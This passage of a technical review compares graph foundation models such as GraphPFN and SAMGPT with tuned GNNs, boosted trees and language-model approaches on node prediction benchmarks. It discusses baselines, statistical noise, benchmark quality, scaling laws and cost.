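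The eight baselines are two implementations each of a graph convolutional network, GraphSAGE, a graph attention network and a transformer in which nodes attend only to their neighbours. All eight include standard improvements such as normalisation and skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. The 100 tuning trials for each baseline and dataset varied the learning rate, width, depth and other settings. For foundation models that allow fine-tuning, Platonov and colleagues tried ten learning rates.

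Results can be far apart, as they are on the hm-categories dataset. Its nodes are 46,500 fashion products, its edges join products that the same customers often buy, and the task is to assign each product to one of 21 categories. The first three rows below come from Bazhenov and colleagues, who used the same split.

| Method | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Most common category for every product | 19.46 |
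| Boosted trees without edges (CatBoost) | 40.72 |
| Boosted trees with neighbours' features (LightGBM) | 56.55 |
| Worst tuned GNN | 62.54 |
| Best tuned GNN | 73.46 |
| MDGFM, fine-tuned | 9.08 |
| OpenGraph, in context | 9.88 |
| AnyGraph, in context | 14.15 |
| SAMGPT, fine-tuned | 14.64 |
| GCOPE, fine-tuned | 19.57 |
| TS-GNN, in context | 20.09 |
| TAG (with LimiX), in context | 58.69 |
| G2T-FM, in context | 58.05 |
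| G2T-FM, fine-tuned | 65.59 |
| GraphPFN, in context | 55.25 |
| GraphPFN, fine-tuned | 78.67 |

Four of the foundation models are less accurate than a baseline that gives every product the same category. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are popular in industry, don't use the graph's edges, yet they are twice as accurate as any of the first six foundation models.

When used in context, GraphPFN scores 18 points below the best tuned GNN and slightly below LightGBM, but fine-tuning adds 23 points and puts it first. All three PFN-based models do badly in context here, possibly because their table models are limited to ten classes, though Platonov and colleagues did not test that explanation.

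### Results on all ten datasets

Fine-tuned GraphPFN came first on all ten datasets. Its lead over the best GNN ranges from 1.0 point on twitch-views to 8.8 on city-roads-L and averages 4.7. Scores are accuracy for hm-categories, average precision for the other classification tasks and $R^2$ for regression, all on a scale where 100 is perfect. The comparison favors the GNNs, because the best GNN for each dataset is whichever of the eight had the highest test score.

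Without fine-tuning, GraphPFN and G2T-FM each beat the best GNN on seven of the ten datasets. TAG runs only on the four classification tasks. It beat the best GNN on three of them with LimiX as its table model, but on only one with TabPFNv2.

The six models that do not use PFNs scored below every tuned GNN on all four classification tasks. They also scored below CatBoost without edges in the tests by Bazhenov and colleagues. None of the six has results for regression, so all nine models can be compared on only four datasets.

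These failures depend partly on the data. In pokec-regions, a social network of 1.6 million users, friends strongly tend to come from the same region. Bazhenov and colleagues report that AnyGraph identified the correct region, out of 183, for 24.7 per cent of users, compared with 9.5 per cent for LightGBM with neighbours' features and 46.5 per cent for the best GNN.

Platonov and colleagues also report a normalised score, which makes the gaps look larger. For a model with result $x$ on some dataset, it is

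$$s = \frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}}.$$

On city-roads-M, the worst model has an $R^2$ of 59.25 and the best has 67.30. The best GNN, at 60.22, therefore gets a normalised score of 0.12, although it explains about 90% as much of the variation in traffic speed as the best model. The normalised scores, averaged over the ten datasets and multiplied by 100, are 100 for fine-tuned GraphPFN and 43 for the best GNN.

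### How much tuning adds

The earlier tests by Bazhenov and colleagues used the same data split as the newer study and one of its two sets of GNN implementations. On hm-categories, their best GNN scored 69.23 per cent and their GraphSAGE 56.75. In the newer study, the best GNN scored 73.46 and GraphSAGE 64.03. The longer search is probably the main reason for the higher scores, although other details of the runs may differ. Against the older best GNN score, GraphPFN's lead on this dataset would have been 9.4 points instead of 5.2.

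More tuning did not improve scores on every dataset. On avazu-ctr, where the task is to predict how often people click on adverts, the best GNN scored 32.4 in the newer study and 33.2 in the older one.

### Who ran the tests

All four researchers who wrote the evaluation also helped to build GraphPFN and G2T-FM, and three of them built GraphLand. As precautions, they ran every model from its official code, gave the GNNs ten times as many tuning trials as their own models, and published GraphLand a year before GraphPFN. However, Eremeev and colleagues had already compared design variants of GraphPFN on some of these datasets, including twitch-views, so GraphPFN's developers knew more about the test data than their rivals did.

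The ten datasets are also not fully independent, because two pairs share a graph and two of the eight distinct graphs are road networks from the same navigation service. The comparison left out some well-known models, including GraphAny and GFT. A team with no stake in GraphPFN should repeat the test on other data. Even so, the leads are mostly several times larger than the variation between runs, and if the researchers favored their own model without noticing, that would hardly explain why six other models lost to boosted trees.

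### What a prediction costs

Once tuned, GNNs predict almost instantly. The next table compares GraphPFN with the graph attention network that ranked best on average among the GNNs for classification. Both ran on A100 graphics processors.

| Dataset | GNN, tuning | GNN, prediction | GraphPFN, tuning | GraphPFN, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tolokers-2 | 3.2 hours | 0.05 s | 0.7 hours | 6 s |
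| city-roads-M | 2.7 hours | 0.02 s | 3.2 hours | 16 s |
| city-reviews | 20 hours | 0.24 s | 26 hours | 91 s |
| hm-prices | 58 hours | 0.18 s | 32 hours | 148 s |

Platonov and colleagues give no times for hm-categories, but on hm-prices, which uses the same graph, GraphPFN takes about 800 times as long as the GNN to make its predictions. TAG is even slower, taking nearly 37 minutes on city-reviews.

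By default, GraphPFN averages ten predictions, made one after another. Making only one takes a tenth of the time and lowers its fine-tuned score on hm-prices from 81.1 to 80.2, still far above the best GNN's 75.4. Its memory use is harder to reduce. Fine-tuning on city-reviews needs 147 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte processor can hold, while the attention network needs 18.

A wait of two and a half minutes is no problem for a shop that re-sorts its catalogue overnight, but it is too long for a payment company that must approve a transfer in under a second. In-context use avoids the tuning times in the table but not the prediction times.

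### Eight models with one or five labels per class

Yu and colleagues evaluate eight self-supervised models for users who have very few labels. Five are GCOPE, MDGPT, MDGFM, SAMGPT and GFT. The other three rely more on text or other media. G2P2 matches documents to their nodes, GraphCLIP matches subgraphs to summaries written by a language model, and UniGraph2 combines text with other kinds of data, such as images.

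The 33 datasets cover seven topics, from citations to proteins, and six formats, including graphs with several node types, graphs that change over time and graphs with text. The study has four settings:

1. Pre-train on 20 varied datasets and test on the other 13.
2. Pre-train on the same 20 and test on datasets from among them, using labels that pre-training did not.
3. Pre-train on three citation networks and test mainly on other topics.
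4. Pre-train on six datasets in a basic format (static, homophilous, without text or multiple node types) and test on other formats.

Five random seeds for each of the 50 sets of labelled examples give every dataset 250 runs with one label per class and 250 with five. The next table shows accuracy with one label per class for all nine node classification datasets. The baseline is the better of a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph attention network (GAT), both trained only on the new graph.

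| Dataset | One label: baseline | One label: best foundation model | Five labels: baseline | Five labels: best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 48.6 | 53.6 (GFT) | 65.7 | 65.7 (GFT) |
| ogbn-mag | 5.8 | 5.9 (MDGPT) | 11.3 | 11.9 (MDGPT) |
| Wikipedia | 48.0 | 56.5 (SAMGPT) | 48.1 | 58.1 (SAMGPT) |
| Actor | 26.5 | 31.7 (MDGPT) | 40.5 | 41.3 (MDGPT) |
| Chameleon | 26.7 | 28.7 (SAMGPT) | 35.7 | 37.9 (SAMGPT) |
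| Products | 22.1 | 22.7 (SAMGPT) | 43.7 | 31.2 (SAMGPT) |
| T-Finance | 53.9 | 63.0 (G2P2) | 59.1 | 69.1 (UniGraph2) |
| DGraph | 33.5 | 39.6 (GraphCLIP) | 41.2 | 43.5 (G2P2) |
| ogbn-proteins | 51.5 | 52.3 (SAMGPT) | 51.8 | 54.5 (SAMGPT) |

With one label per class, the best foundation model leads on all nine datasets. But five different models share those wins, and a user cannot know in advance which will be best, so it is more realistic to follow a single model. SAMGPT leads the GCN by an average of 4.0 points with one label per class and 2.4 with five. Most of that lead comes from Wikipedia and T-Finance. On the other seven datasets, SAMGPT leads by 1.6 points with one label but trails by 0.4 with five.

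With five labels per class, the baselines also clearly outperform the foundation models on some edge classification tasks. On Wiki, a large knowledge graph, the GCN scores 21.5 per cent and the best foundation model scores 15.2 per cent.

Accuracy is a poor measure for some of these tasks. Wikipedia and T-Finance have two classes each, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. On T-Finance, the GCN's one-label accuracy is 42.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 39.5 points. Such a wide spread suggests the GCN often puts nearly all accounts in one class, which makes it almost entirely right in some runs and almost entirely wrong in others. A foundation model that avoids this gains many points without necessarily being good at detecting fraud.

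### Are the gaps larger than the noise?

In the study by Yu and colleagues, the GCN scores 52.73 ± 16.49 on BZR, a set of molecules that are active or inactive against a receptor, and SAMGPT, the best foundation model, scores 56.06 ± 17.10. The gap of 3.33 points is about a fifth of either standard deviation. Many of the study's other gaps are also smaller than one standard deviation.

The standard deviation describes how much a result varies from one set of labels to the next, which matters to a user who has only one set. If the two models' scores vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

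$$\sqrt{16.49^2 + 17.10^2} = 23.8,$$

and SAMGPT beats the GCN in about 56 per cent of cases. For someone with a single labelled molecule per class, choosing SAMGPT is only slightly better than choosing at random.

Whether SAMGPT is better on average is a separate question, because an average over many runs is more precise than one run. If the 250 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $23.8/\sqrt{250} = 1.5$ points, and a gap of 3.33 would be fairly good evidence that SAMGPT is better. But the runs use only 50 sets of labels, with five seeds each. If the extra seeds add little new information, the standard error is nearer $23.8/\sqrt{50} = 3.4$, and the gap could easily be chance. Comparing the models on each set of labels separately would remove much of this noise, since an unlucky set probably hurts both. That comparison requires the spread of the differences,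 but Yu and colleagues report only the spread of each model's scores.

### When training on the target graph wins

In the second setting, Yu and colleagues compare the foundation models with methods that pre-train on the target graph alone. With five labels per class on Cora, GraphPrompt scores 72.8 per cent, the GCN 69.9 and the best foundation model, UniGraph2, 64.4. The foundation models were also pre-trained on Cora, along with 19 other datasets that may have lowered their accuracy on it. The models' designs also differ, so the extra datasets may not be the only cause of the gap.

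With one label per class, GraphPrompt also beats all eight models on Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions. Yu and colleagues count HIV, a set of molecules, as another win for GraphPrompt. It wins there on macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, but GCOPE has higher accuracy.

Specialised methods do well on some kinds of graph. On ACM, a citation graph with several types of node, HeCo scores 86.8 per cent with five labels, while the best foundation model scores 80.2. On the heterophilous Wisconsin graph, the foundation model GFT scores 57.2, compared with 49.2 for DSSL, a pre-training method for such graphs. But FAGCN, a GNN designed for heterophily and trained from scratch, scores 59.4. The plain GCN scores only 42.9, so a reader who compared GFT with that baseline alone would credit pre-training with a gain that a better choice of network also provides.

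Adapting the foundation models also takes longer. The five-label runs on Cora took a total of 258 seconds for the GCN and 1,262 seconds for SAMGPT, which was less accurate.

### Does more varied pre-training help?

Yu and colleagues conclude that pre-training on a wider range of topics usually helps. They compared each model's results after pre-training on 20 varied datasets and on three citation networks. In five of seven topics, the varied collection gave better results in at least half of the comparisons.

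This is weak evidence, because the varied collection would give the better score in about half of the comparisons by chance even if variety made no difference. It is also much larger, so any benefit could come from the amount of data. On BZR, a molecule dataset, SAMGPT did slightly worse after training on the mixture (56.1 per cent) than on citations alone (59.3 per cent), even though the mixture included other molecules. Yu and colleagues infer that similarity of topic is a poor guide to what will transfer. That is a reasonable reading, because two graphs on the same topic can have quite different features, labels and structure.

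Compared with pre-training on the basic format, pre-training on a mixture of graph formats tended to help on heterophilous graphs, knowledge graphs and graphs with text. On PubMed, for example, GFT scored 53.6 per cent after the mixture and 45.3 per cent after the basic format. GFT uses text-based input, and the basic format gave it no text to learn from. The mixture tended to hurt on graphs with several node types and on graphs that change over time. On ogbn-mag, which has four node types, SAMGPT scored 5.3 per cent after the mixture and 7.4 per cent after the basic format.

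### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The number of labels probably explains much of the difference. One label per class on hm-categories would give 21 labels, while Platonov and colleagues supply about 4,650. A network trained from scratch can learn far more from thousands of examples than from 21. SAMGPT's lead shrinks as the number of labels rises from one to five, which fits this explanation.

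Tuning also differs. Platonov and colleagues searched 100 settings for each improved GNN. Yu and colleagues publish the settings for their eight foundation models but not for the GCN and GAT. Default settings are realistic for a user with one label per class, who has no spare labels for a long search, but good defaults, such as skip connections, require no labels.

The datasets also suit different model designs. Most GraphLand datasets combine numbers and categories, such as a road segment's length and whether trucks may use it. Several of the graphs Yu and colleagues used contain text, which some of their models were built to use.

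Finally, the two studies mostly test different models, with only GCOPE, MDGFM and SAMGPT appearing in both. Yu and colleagues exclude models pre-trained on labelled data, which also rules out GraphPFN. Their conclusion that foundation models are promising is therefore about a different group of models from the PFN-based ones that Platonov and colleagues found to win.

One experiment could separate these causes. It would run the same models (SAMGPT, GFT, GraphPFN, a plain GCN and an improved one) on two or three graphs from each study, such as PubMed, Products, hm-categories and tolokers-2. The number of labels would rise in steps from one per class to 10 per cent of nodes, and every model would receive the same labelled nodes at each step. Each GNN would run once with fixed default hyperparameters and once with hyperparameters tuned by cross-validation on those labels alone.

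If SAMGPT beats the tuned GCN on hm-categories with one label per class but loses to it with a hundred, the number of labels is the main cause. If it beats only the plain GCN, even with one label, the weak baseline is the main cause. If it wins on PubMed and loses on hm-categories with equally few labels, the data matter most. Results for GraphPFN with one or five labels would be useful in any case, since neither study includes them.

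### Are the test graphs good enough?

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* that many standard datasets cannot show whether a graph method is useful. They say the field concentrates on narrow problems, such as predicting the properties of small molecules from two-dimensional graphs, even though those properties depend on the molecules' three-dimensional shape. They also object that developers often turn data into graphs without checking whether the edges help.

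One test of whether the edges matter replaced the bonds in three molecular datasets with a Cayley graph, a regular pattern of connections that contains no chemical information. In five of nine comparisons, networks did at least as well with the Cayley graph as with the real bonds, though on one dataset every network did better with the real bonds. Each score averages only three runs, and some standard deviations exceed seven points.

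Their evidence on weak baselines is stronger. For years, papers on graph transformers quoted an error of 0.1195, from 2021, for GINE, an ordinary GNN, on a large molecular dataset. A retuned GINE reached 0.0913, close to the transformers' 0.083 to 0.091. It also has six times as many parameters, so better settings don't explain all of the improvement.

They criticise a 2023 study by Platonov and others for adding improvements to the baseline GNNs without measuring how much these contributed. When they removed the additions, the GCN's accuracy on the Roman Empire dataset fell from 73.7 to 44.4 per cent. Half of the baselines in the 2026 evaluation use the same improved designs, which makes the test harder for foundation models and strengthens the case for GraphPFN. But since two networks called "GCN" can differ by 29 points, a win over "GCN" means little unless the design is specified.

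Bechler-Speicher and colleagues doubt that any true graph foundation model exists yet, but they do not reject pre-training. In a small trial, they trained one shared network on images, molecules and software call graphs together. A transformer version classified software better than one trained on that task alone (88.9 against 81.9 per cent), but made larger errors on molecules. They ran this part of the trial only once.

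GraphLand addresses some of these complaints. Bazhenov and colleagues require at least 10,000 nodes per graph and check that the edges are useful by comparing each GNN with the same network without message passing. On hm-categories, adding message passing raises accuracy from 37.7 to as much as 69.2 per cent. They also provide splits by date for most datasets. These lower nearly all scores, so the random splits in the 2026 evaluation probably inflate every model's scores. However, GraphLand contains no molecules, and eight of its 14 datasets come from one technology company's services.

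The older graphs have more basic faults. Platonov and colleagues point out that one class in Texas contains a single node, and that Chameleon has many duplicated nodes, so a labelled node may be a copy of a test node. Yu and colleagues use both graphs, pre-training on Texas and testing on Chameleon.

*GraphBench* (2025) responds to the complaint about narrow problems. It covers social science, chip design, logic, optimisation and earth systems, with tasks on nodes, edges and whole graphs as well as graph generation. Each dataset comes with a realistic split and a script that computes the right metric. Ten of the twelve people who wrote the 2025 criticism also co-wrote *GraphBench*. But it has few ordinary node prediction tasks, so it is poorly suited to testing whether GraphPFN's lead holds beyond GraphLand.

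### A checklist for accuracy claims

1. Compare the score with trivial answers, such as the most common class or a coin toss, and with boosted trees that ignore the edges.
2. Find out how the baseline GNN was built and tuned. Distrust a baseline score copied from an old paper or published without settings.
3. Compare the number of labels with your own, and look for another test if the two are very different.
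4. Check whether the score is for in-context use or fine-tuning. For GraphPFN on hm-categories, the difference was 23 points.
5. Ask whether the test graphs were in the pre-training data, or whether the developers used them to choose between designs.
6. Follow one model across all the datasets. A winner picked afterwards for each dataset is not a model that anyone can download.
7. Look for differences measured on the same labelled nodes, with their spread. Separate averages with large standard deviations leave the ranking in doubt.
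8. Read the gaps in the table. A model may have run out of memory or time, or be unable to predict numbers.
9. Check the prediction time and memory on a graph as large as yours.
10. See who ran the test, and give more weight to results from people who did not build the winner.
11. Before committing, compare the model on your own graph with an improved GNN and with boosted trees that include neighbours' averages.

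## Using language models on graphs, and how the two kinds of model compare

Boosted trees and tuned GNNs are not the only alternatives to a graph foundation model. A user can also give the graph to a general language model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, and ask for the answer in words. There are four main ways to do this:

1. A program writes out the graph, or the part of it around one node, as text in the prompt.
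2. A small trained network turns nodes into vectors that take the place of words in the prompt, as in LLaGA and GraphGPT.
3. Developers add graph layers to the language model and train the combination, as in GOFA.
4. The language model calls graph software, or writes code and receives the results.

### One query as text and as graph tokens

*Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) uses node 133 of Cora as an example. The node is a paper called "A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Job-Shop Scheduling", and the task is to assign it to one of seven topics. The node has edges to six other papers. Four are labelled "reinforcement learning", one is labelled "neural networks", and the sixth paper's label is hidden.

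In the text version, the prompt gives the seven topics, the paper's title, and each neighbour's title and label, with "None" in place of the hidden label. A longer version adds the papers two steps away. The language model processes this as ordinary text and ends its reply with a topic number. This is in-context learning. The query is easy because the title contains the name of the topic and four of the five known labels match it.

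LLaGA starts by turning each title into a vector with a text encoder. It then arranges the papers around node 133 in a tree of fixed shape. If each node in the tree has three children and there are two levels below the root, the tree has $1 + 3 + 9 = 13$ places, and a placeholder fills any place without a paper. Each place $i$ has a text vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ and a vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ that encodes its position in the tree. A trained matrix $\mathbf{W}$, the projector, maps the two together to the width of the language model:

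$$\mathbf{t}_i = \mathbf{W} \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{x}_i \\ \mathbf{u}_i \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 13 vectors go into the prompt as if they were words, followed by the question in plain language. Developers train $\mathbf{W}$ on nodes with known labels to make the right answer more probable, and leave the language model unchanged. With text vectors of length 768 and a language model 4,096 wide, the projector needs about 3.1 million weights for the text, far fewer than the billions in the language model.

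This is much shorter than writing out 13 titles, but it compresses each paper into a single vector and leaves out the neighbours' labels. Labels can help LLaGA only during the training of $\mathbf{W}$, whereas the text prompt shows that four neighbours are about reinforcement learning.

GraphGPT runs a GNN before the projector, so each graph token already combines a node with its neighbours. (A different model, also called GraphGPT, has an ID for every node, and Mao and colleagues counted it as an early success.) Zhou and colleagues point out that methods like the first GraphGPT avoid rewriting the graph as text but depend on a stable alignment between graph vectors and language vectors.

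GOFA places graph layers between the layers of a language model, so information can pass along the edges at several stages of processing. According to Li and colleagues, it is pre-trained to predict the next token, as in ordinary language modelling. Like LLaGA and GraphGPT, GOFA needs access to the language model's internals, so it cannot work with models that companies offer only as an online service. Developers have to repeat the training to switch to a better language model.

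### Letting the language model query the graph

Finkelshtein and colleagues also tested two ways of using tools, mainly with OpenAI's o4-mini. In one, the model chose from fixed actions such as fetching a node's neighbours, text or label. In the other, Graph-as-Code, it wrote short commands to search a table with columns for text, neighbours and labels. For node 133, it fetched the title with its first command and the neighbours' labels with its second, then answered.

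The table below gives accuracy in per cent. The simple rule is the better of two methods that ignore text: choosing the most common class, and label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges.

| Graph | Simple rule | Node's own text | Best prompt with neighbours | Graph-as-Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.6 | 64.2 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Arxiv | 68.0 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| Products | 70.4 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
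| Photo | 75.3 | 69.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| WikiCS | 71.9 | 74.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Cornell | 42.4 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 92.7 |
| Texas | 78.9 | 53.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Instagram | 65.1 | 48.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 |

The language model did best on all eight graphs when it wrote code, but this often beat the best prompt by less than one point. Finkelshtein and colleagues state that every way of using the language model consistently beats the classic baselines on heterophilous graphs. Their figures for Texas contradict this, although the Texas test set has only about 37 pages. On Instagram, always choosing the more common of the two classes would have beaten the language model by almost nine points.

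On five graphs with long texts, they also compared Graph-as-Code with trained networks, using published scores for the networks rather than rerunning them. Graph-as-Code beat the better of two plain GNNs on four of the five graphs, by 0.2 to 6 points. But the best hybrid of a language model and a graph method beat it on all five, by 0.7 to 11.8 points. LLaGA was the best hybrid on four of them. The hybrids had the advantage of training on the target graph's labels, which Graph-as-Code could only look up.

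Stronger language models have come out since these tests, and they may well do better. Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 raised Graph-as-Code's average on seven graphs, though only slightly, from 80.8 to 82.7 per cent.

### Does the language model use the edges?

To find out whether the edges matter, Finkelshtein and colleagues shuffled them at random. This preserved the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have one edge, how many have two, and so on) but destroyed any meaningful pattern. On Cora, the accuracy of the two-step prompt fell from 83.4 to 44.5 per cent and that of Graph-as-Code from 85.2 to 56.5. Both are below the 64.2 per cent that the title alone would have given. The language model therefore uses the neighbours, and it did not reliably ignore them when their topics had nothing to do with the paper's title.

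When all the edges were deleted, Graph-as-Code stayed accurate as long as the text was intact, but the accuracy of prompting collapsed. A prompt can include only other papers reached through edges, while code can search the whole table for papers with similar titles and look up their labels.

Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, tested whether LLaGA's tree arrangement matters by training versions of LLaGA on six graphs with Vicuna-7B, an older language model. The version given the tree averaged 69.5 per cent, the one given an unordered sample of direct neighbours 74.5, and the one given only the node's own text 75.3. Most of the differences came from two heterophilous graphs. On the other four, the averages were 75.5, 76.3 and 74.6, in the same order, so the neighbours' texts added a point or two and arranging them in a tree did not help further.

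They also replaced the GNN in a GraphGPT-style design with a plain network that ignores edges. On the same four graphs, the plain network averaged 75.5 per cent and a graph convolutional network averaged 75.2 per cent. A plain network also did about as well as GNNs on three sets of molecules.

On Cora, adding neighbours raised o4-mini's score by 19 points but the Vicuna models' scores by less than four. One likely reason is that o4-mini had no training on Cora and learned the graph's labels from the neighbours in its prompt, while the Vicuna models had already trained on many labelled papers. In both studies, the edges seem to help mostly by identifying which other nodes' texts and labels are relevant. There is much less evidence that the language models use the graph's wider structure.

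### Were the test papers in the training data?

Cora and Arxiv have been online for years, so a language model may have memorised some of the answers. *Harnessing Explanations* (2023) introduced a new graph of 46,198 papers, all from 2023, because nobody outside OpenAI could check which papers GPT-3.5 had trained on. *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts, and Why?* (2023) introduced a similar graph, arxiv-2023.

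*Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) used arxiv-2023 to test Llama-2-13B, whose training data ended in September 2022. The model classified 55.2 per cent of older papers correctly from each paper's own text, and 57.7 per cent of the new papers in arxiv-2023. A graph convolutional network (GCN) fell from 69.9 to 65.3 per cent, so the new graph was not easier. If memorised answers had inflated the language model's score on the older papers, its score should have fallen more than the GCN's, but it rose.

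This is good evidence about Llama-2 but weak evidence about current models. A language model trained in 2025 or 2026 was probably trained on the 2023 papers too, so a fair test would need papers from after its training cut-off. Finkelshtein and colleagues did not run such a test on o4-mini or GPT-5.

### Graph algorithms

Classical problems such as finding the shortest path between two nodes avoid this difficulty, because a program can generate new graphs for every test. These graphs also contain no informative text, so the language model has to use the edges.

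In *GTA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 24 such problems, using graphs of 6 to 60 nodes and not letting the models run code. They wrote each graph in four formats: prose, structured text, a list of neighbours and an adjacency matrix. Accuracy depended heavily on the format, ranging from 60.5 to 89.1 per cent when the task was to decide whether a path joins two nodes in a sparse graph. Prose tended to work best on sparse graphs and matrices on dense ones. Supplying all four formats at once lowered accuracy, with GPT-4o falling from 47.6 per cent with its best format to 40.3 per cent. The strongest model tested, o3-mini, which dates from early 2025, scored between 87 and 90 per cent in every format.

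In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, mainly open-weight ones from 2025, on graphs of up to 160 nodes cut from real networks. Most of the models got fewer than half the answers right once a graph had more than 120 nodes. The models made mistakes in individual steps, lost track of the graph and spent much of their reasoning on checks that seldom corrected anything.

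Newer language models do considerably better. On a benchmark that Snorkel AI built and runs, GPT-5 scores 72 per cent and GPT-5.4 scores 84.5. In a harder test, the model must carry out a breadth-first search, which works outwards from a node one step at a time, on a graph that takes up more than 128,000 tokens. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a third-party tally, lists scores of 80.0 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4 for GPT-5.5. Neither set of scores includes the latest models.

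Letting the model run code removes most of the difficulty. Finkelshtein and colleagues asked o4-mini for shortest paths in random graphs of 50 nodes. With Graph-as-Code it made no errors at any path length, because it wrote a standard search program and the computer ran it. With fixed actions it began to make errors on paths of three steps. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite another method that writes and runs code, which scored between 92.7 and 99.9 per cent on five benchmarks.

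These successes don't automatically carry over to predicting node properties. A textbook algorithm can find the shortest path in any graph, but none can work out from a node's neighbours what category a product belongs to or whether an account is fraudulent. A model has to learn from data how features and edges relate to labels.

### Training data and scaling laws

The case for foundation models in language rests partly on scaling laws, which predict how much the loss falls as developers add parameters and training text. Wang and colleagues note that graph models have no such established laws. Graph models also lack comparable data. Language models train on trillions of words about almost every subject, while GFT's collection has about 22 million nodes, nearly all of them atoms.

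The largest measurement on graphs so far comes from Meta. Bechler-Speicher, Gottlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models*, trained networks with between a million and four billion parameters on up to a billion edges of a private company graph. The networks learned to predict hidden edges. The researchers fitted the loss on held-out edges with a formula from language modelling:

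$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.703} + \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.188}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training edges, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The constants are $N_c \approx 21{,}000$ and $D_c \approx 4.7$.

The formula also gives a rough idea of when adding parameters stops helping much. With a billion edges, the data term is 0.027. The size term is 0.066 at a million parameters, 0.0026 at 100 million and 0.0002 at four billion. Growing the model from a million to 100 million parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 0.063, but growing it further to four billion lowers the loss by only another 0.0024. After that, nearly all further improvement has to come from more data, and ten times as many edges would cut the data term by only 35 per cent.

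Pre-training a version with 1.4 billion parameters took at most 12 hours on 64 graphics processors. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then froze it and trained a small network on its outputs. They report better results than task-specific models on all ten of the company's tasks. However, they kept the graph models they compared it with about as small as this added network, so the results do not show how a large graph model would have done.

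The graphs in the ten tasks were not in the pre-training data, but they came from the same company and used the same general system of node types. The scaling law is therefore good evidence that training on more data of one kind helps, but not that adding molecules or citation networks would help. The evidence that variety helps is weaker. Most of TS-GNN's gain from additional training graphs came from two university web graphs, and ULTRA stopped improving after three knowledge graphs. For molecules, *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) cites work by Frey and colleagues in which force predictions tended to improve as networks became deeper and wider.

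There is also no simple rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger graph model and more data. In language modelling, the context has a fixed length, so each training token takes about the same amount of compute, but the compute needed for a training edge in a graph depends on the size of its neighbourhood, which varies between graphs.

### Instructions, numbers and cost

A language model can take on a new task from a description alone. If a shop creates a category for reflective running clothes, a sentence defining it may be enough for the model to start sorting products. GraphPFN would need labelled products first. Among graph models, only those built on text descriptions, such as One for All, can do something similar. Bahi attributes this strength to text, which gives graphs a shared vocabulary they otherwise lack.

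Text helps much less when features are numeric. All 14 graphs in the study by Finkelshtein and colleagues describe their nodes in words, so the study doesn't test predictions of prices or traffic speeds. Graph-as-Code can average the prices of neighbouring products, but it can run only one table command per step, which is far too restrictive for training a good predictor.

Graphs can also be too large for a language model's input. On WikiCS, the text within two steps of a node averages 1,157,000 tokens, almost six times as many as o4-mini accepts. Graph-as-Code needs about 57,000 because it retrieves only the data it queries. Some newer language models accept about a million tokens, but just listing the 1.2 million edges of city-reviews would take 12 million, at ten tokens per edge.

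On Photo, a graph of 48,362 products, Graph-as-Code used an average of 41,500 tokens and 128 seconds per product. Classifying every product this way would take about 2 billion tokens, which would cost $2,000 at $1 per million. Running the queries one at a time would take more than two months, but many can run at once. GraphPFN needs 148 seconds to predict prices for all the products in a graph of about the same size, using its own graphics processors. Distilling the language model into a small GNN is a possible compromise.

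### How people check reliability

Developers and outside groups test every major language model on many of the same benchmarks, some of which involve graphs. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on GraphWalks, a set of graph search tasks. Graph models share far fewer benchmarks, and the main ones measure accuracy.

A language model also gives reasons in words, though these may not describe what determined its answer. When o4-mini classified node 133, it cited the neighbour labelled "neural networks" as further support for "reinforcement learning", saying that the two fields are closely related. Similar reasoning could justify almost any label, and the title alone might have produced the same answer. A tester could hide the neighbours' labels or change the title to see whether the answer changes.

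A GNN returns only a label, a number or a vector, so it gives no written explanation that could mislead a reader. Changing the input and checking how the output changes works for both GNNs and language models, and it gives better evidence of what a model relies on than a written explanation does.

In *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs*, a review of ways to combine the two kinds of model, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that good text features make a model less dependent on edges and so harder to mislead by tampering with them. But accuracy still falls sharply when attackers change many edges. They found little work on distribution shift or privacy, and warn that sending a graph to an online language model can expose sensitive data.

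### Will language models absorb graph tasks?

The argument that they will starts with how quickly general language models are improving. They get better at graph problems as a by-product of other work, while graph specialists have to build and pre-train their own models. By writing and running code, language models already solve standard algorithmic problems on small graphs, and on text-rich graphs o4-mini roughly matched plain GNNs without any further training. The low scores of 2025 models on graphs of more than 120 nodes are weak evidence against this view, since newer models do better and running code avoids most of the errors.

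A language model with a full programming environment could also do more than run one-line table commands. It could train boosted trees and a GNN, compare them on held-out labels and keep the best, or it could download GraphPFN and fine-tune it. The language model would then do the analyst's job, while a dedicated model still made the predictions.

The case for dedicated graph models is strongest when the data are numeric or many predictions are needed. A crystal simulation needs new forces at every tiny step, and querying a language model each time would be far too slow. On industrial graphs, fine-tuned GraphPFN beat every tuned GNN, but none of the language-model experiments above used data of that kind. Even on text-rich graphs, where language models should do best, the trained hybrids performed better.

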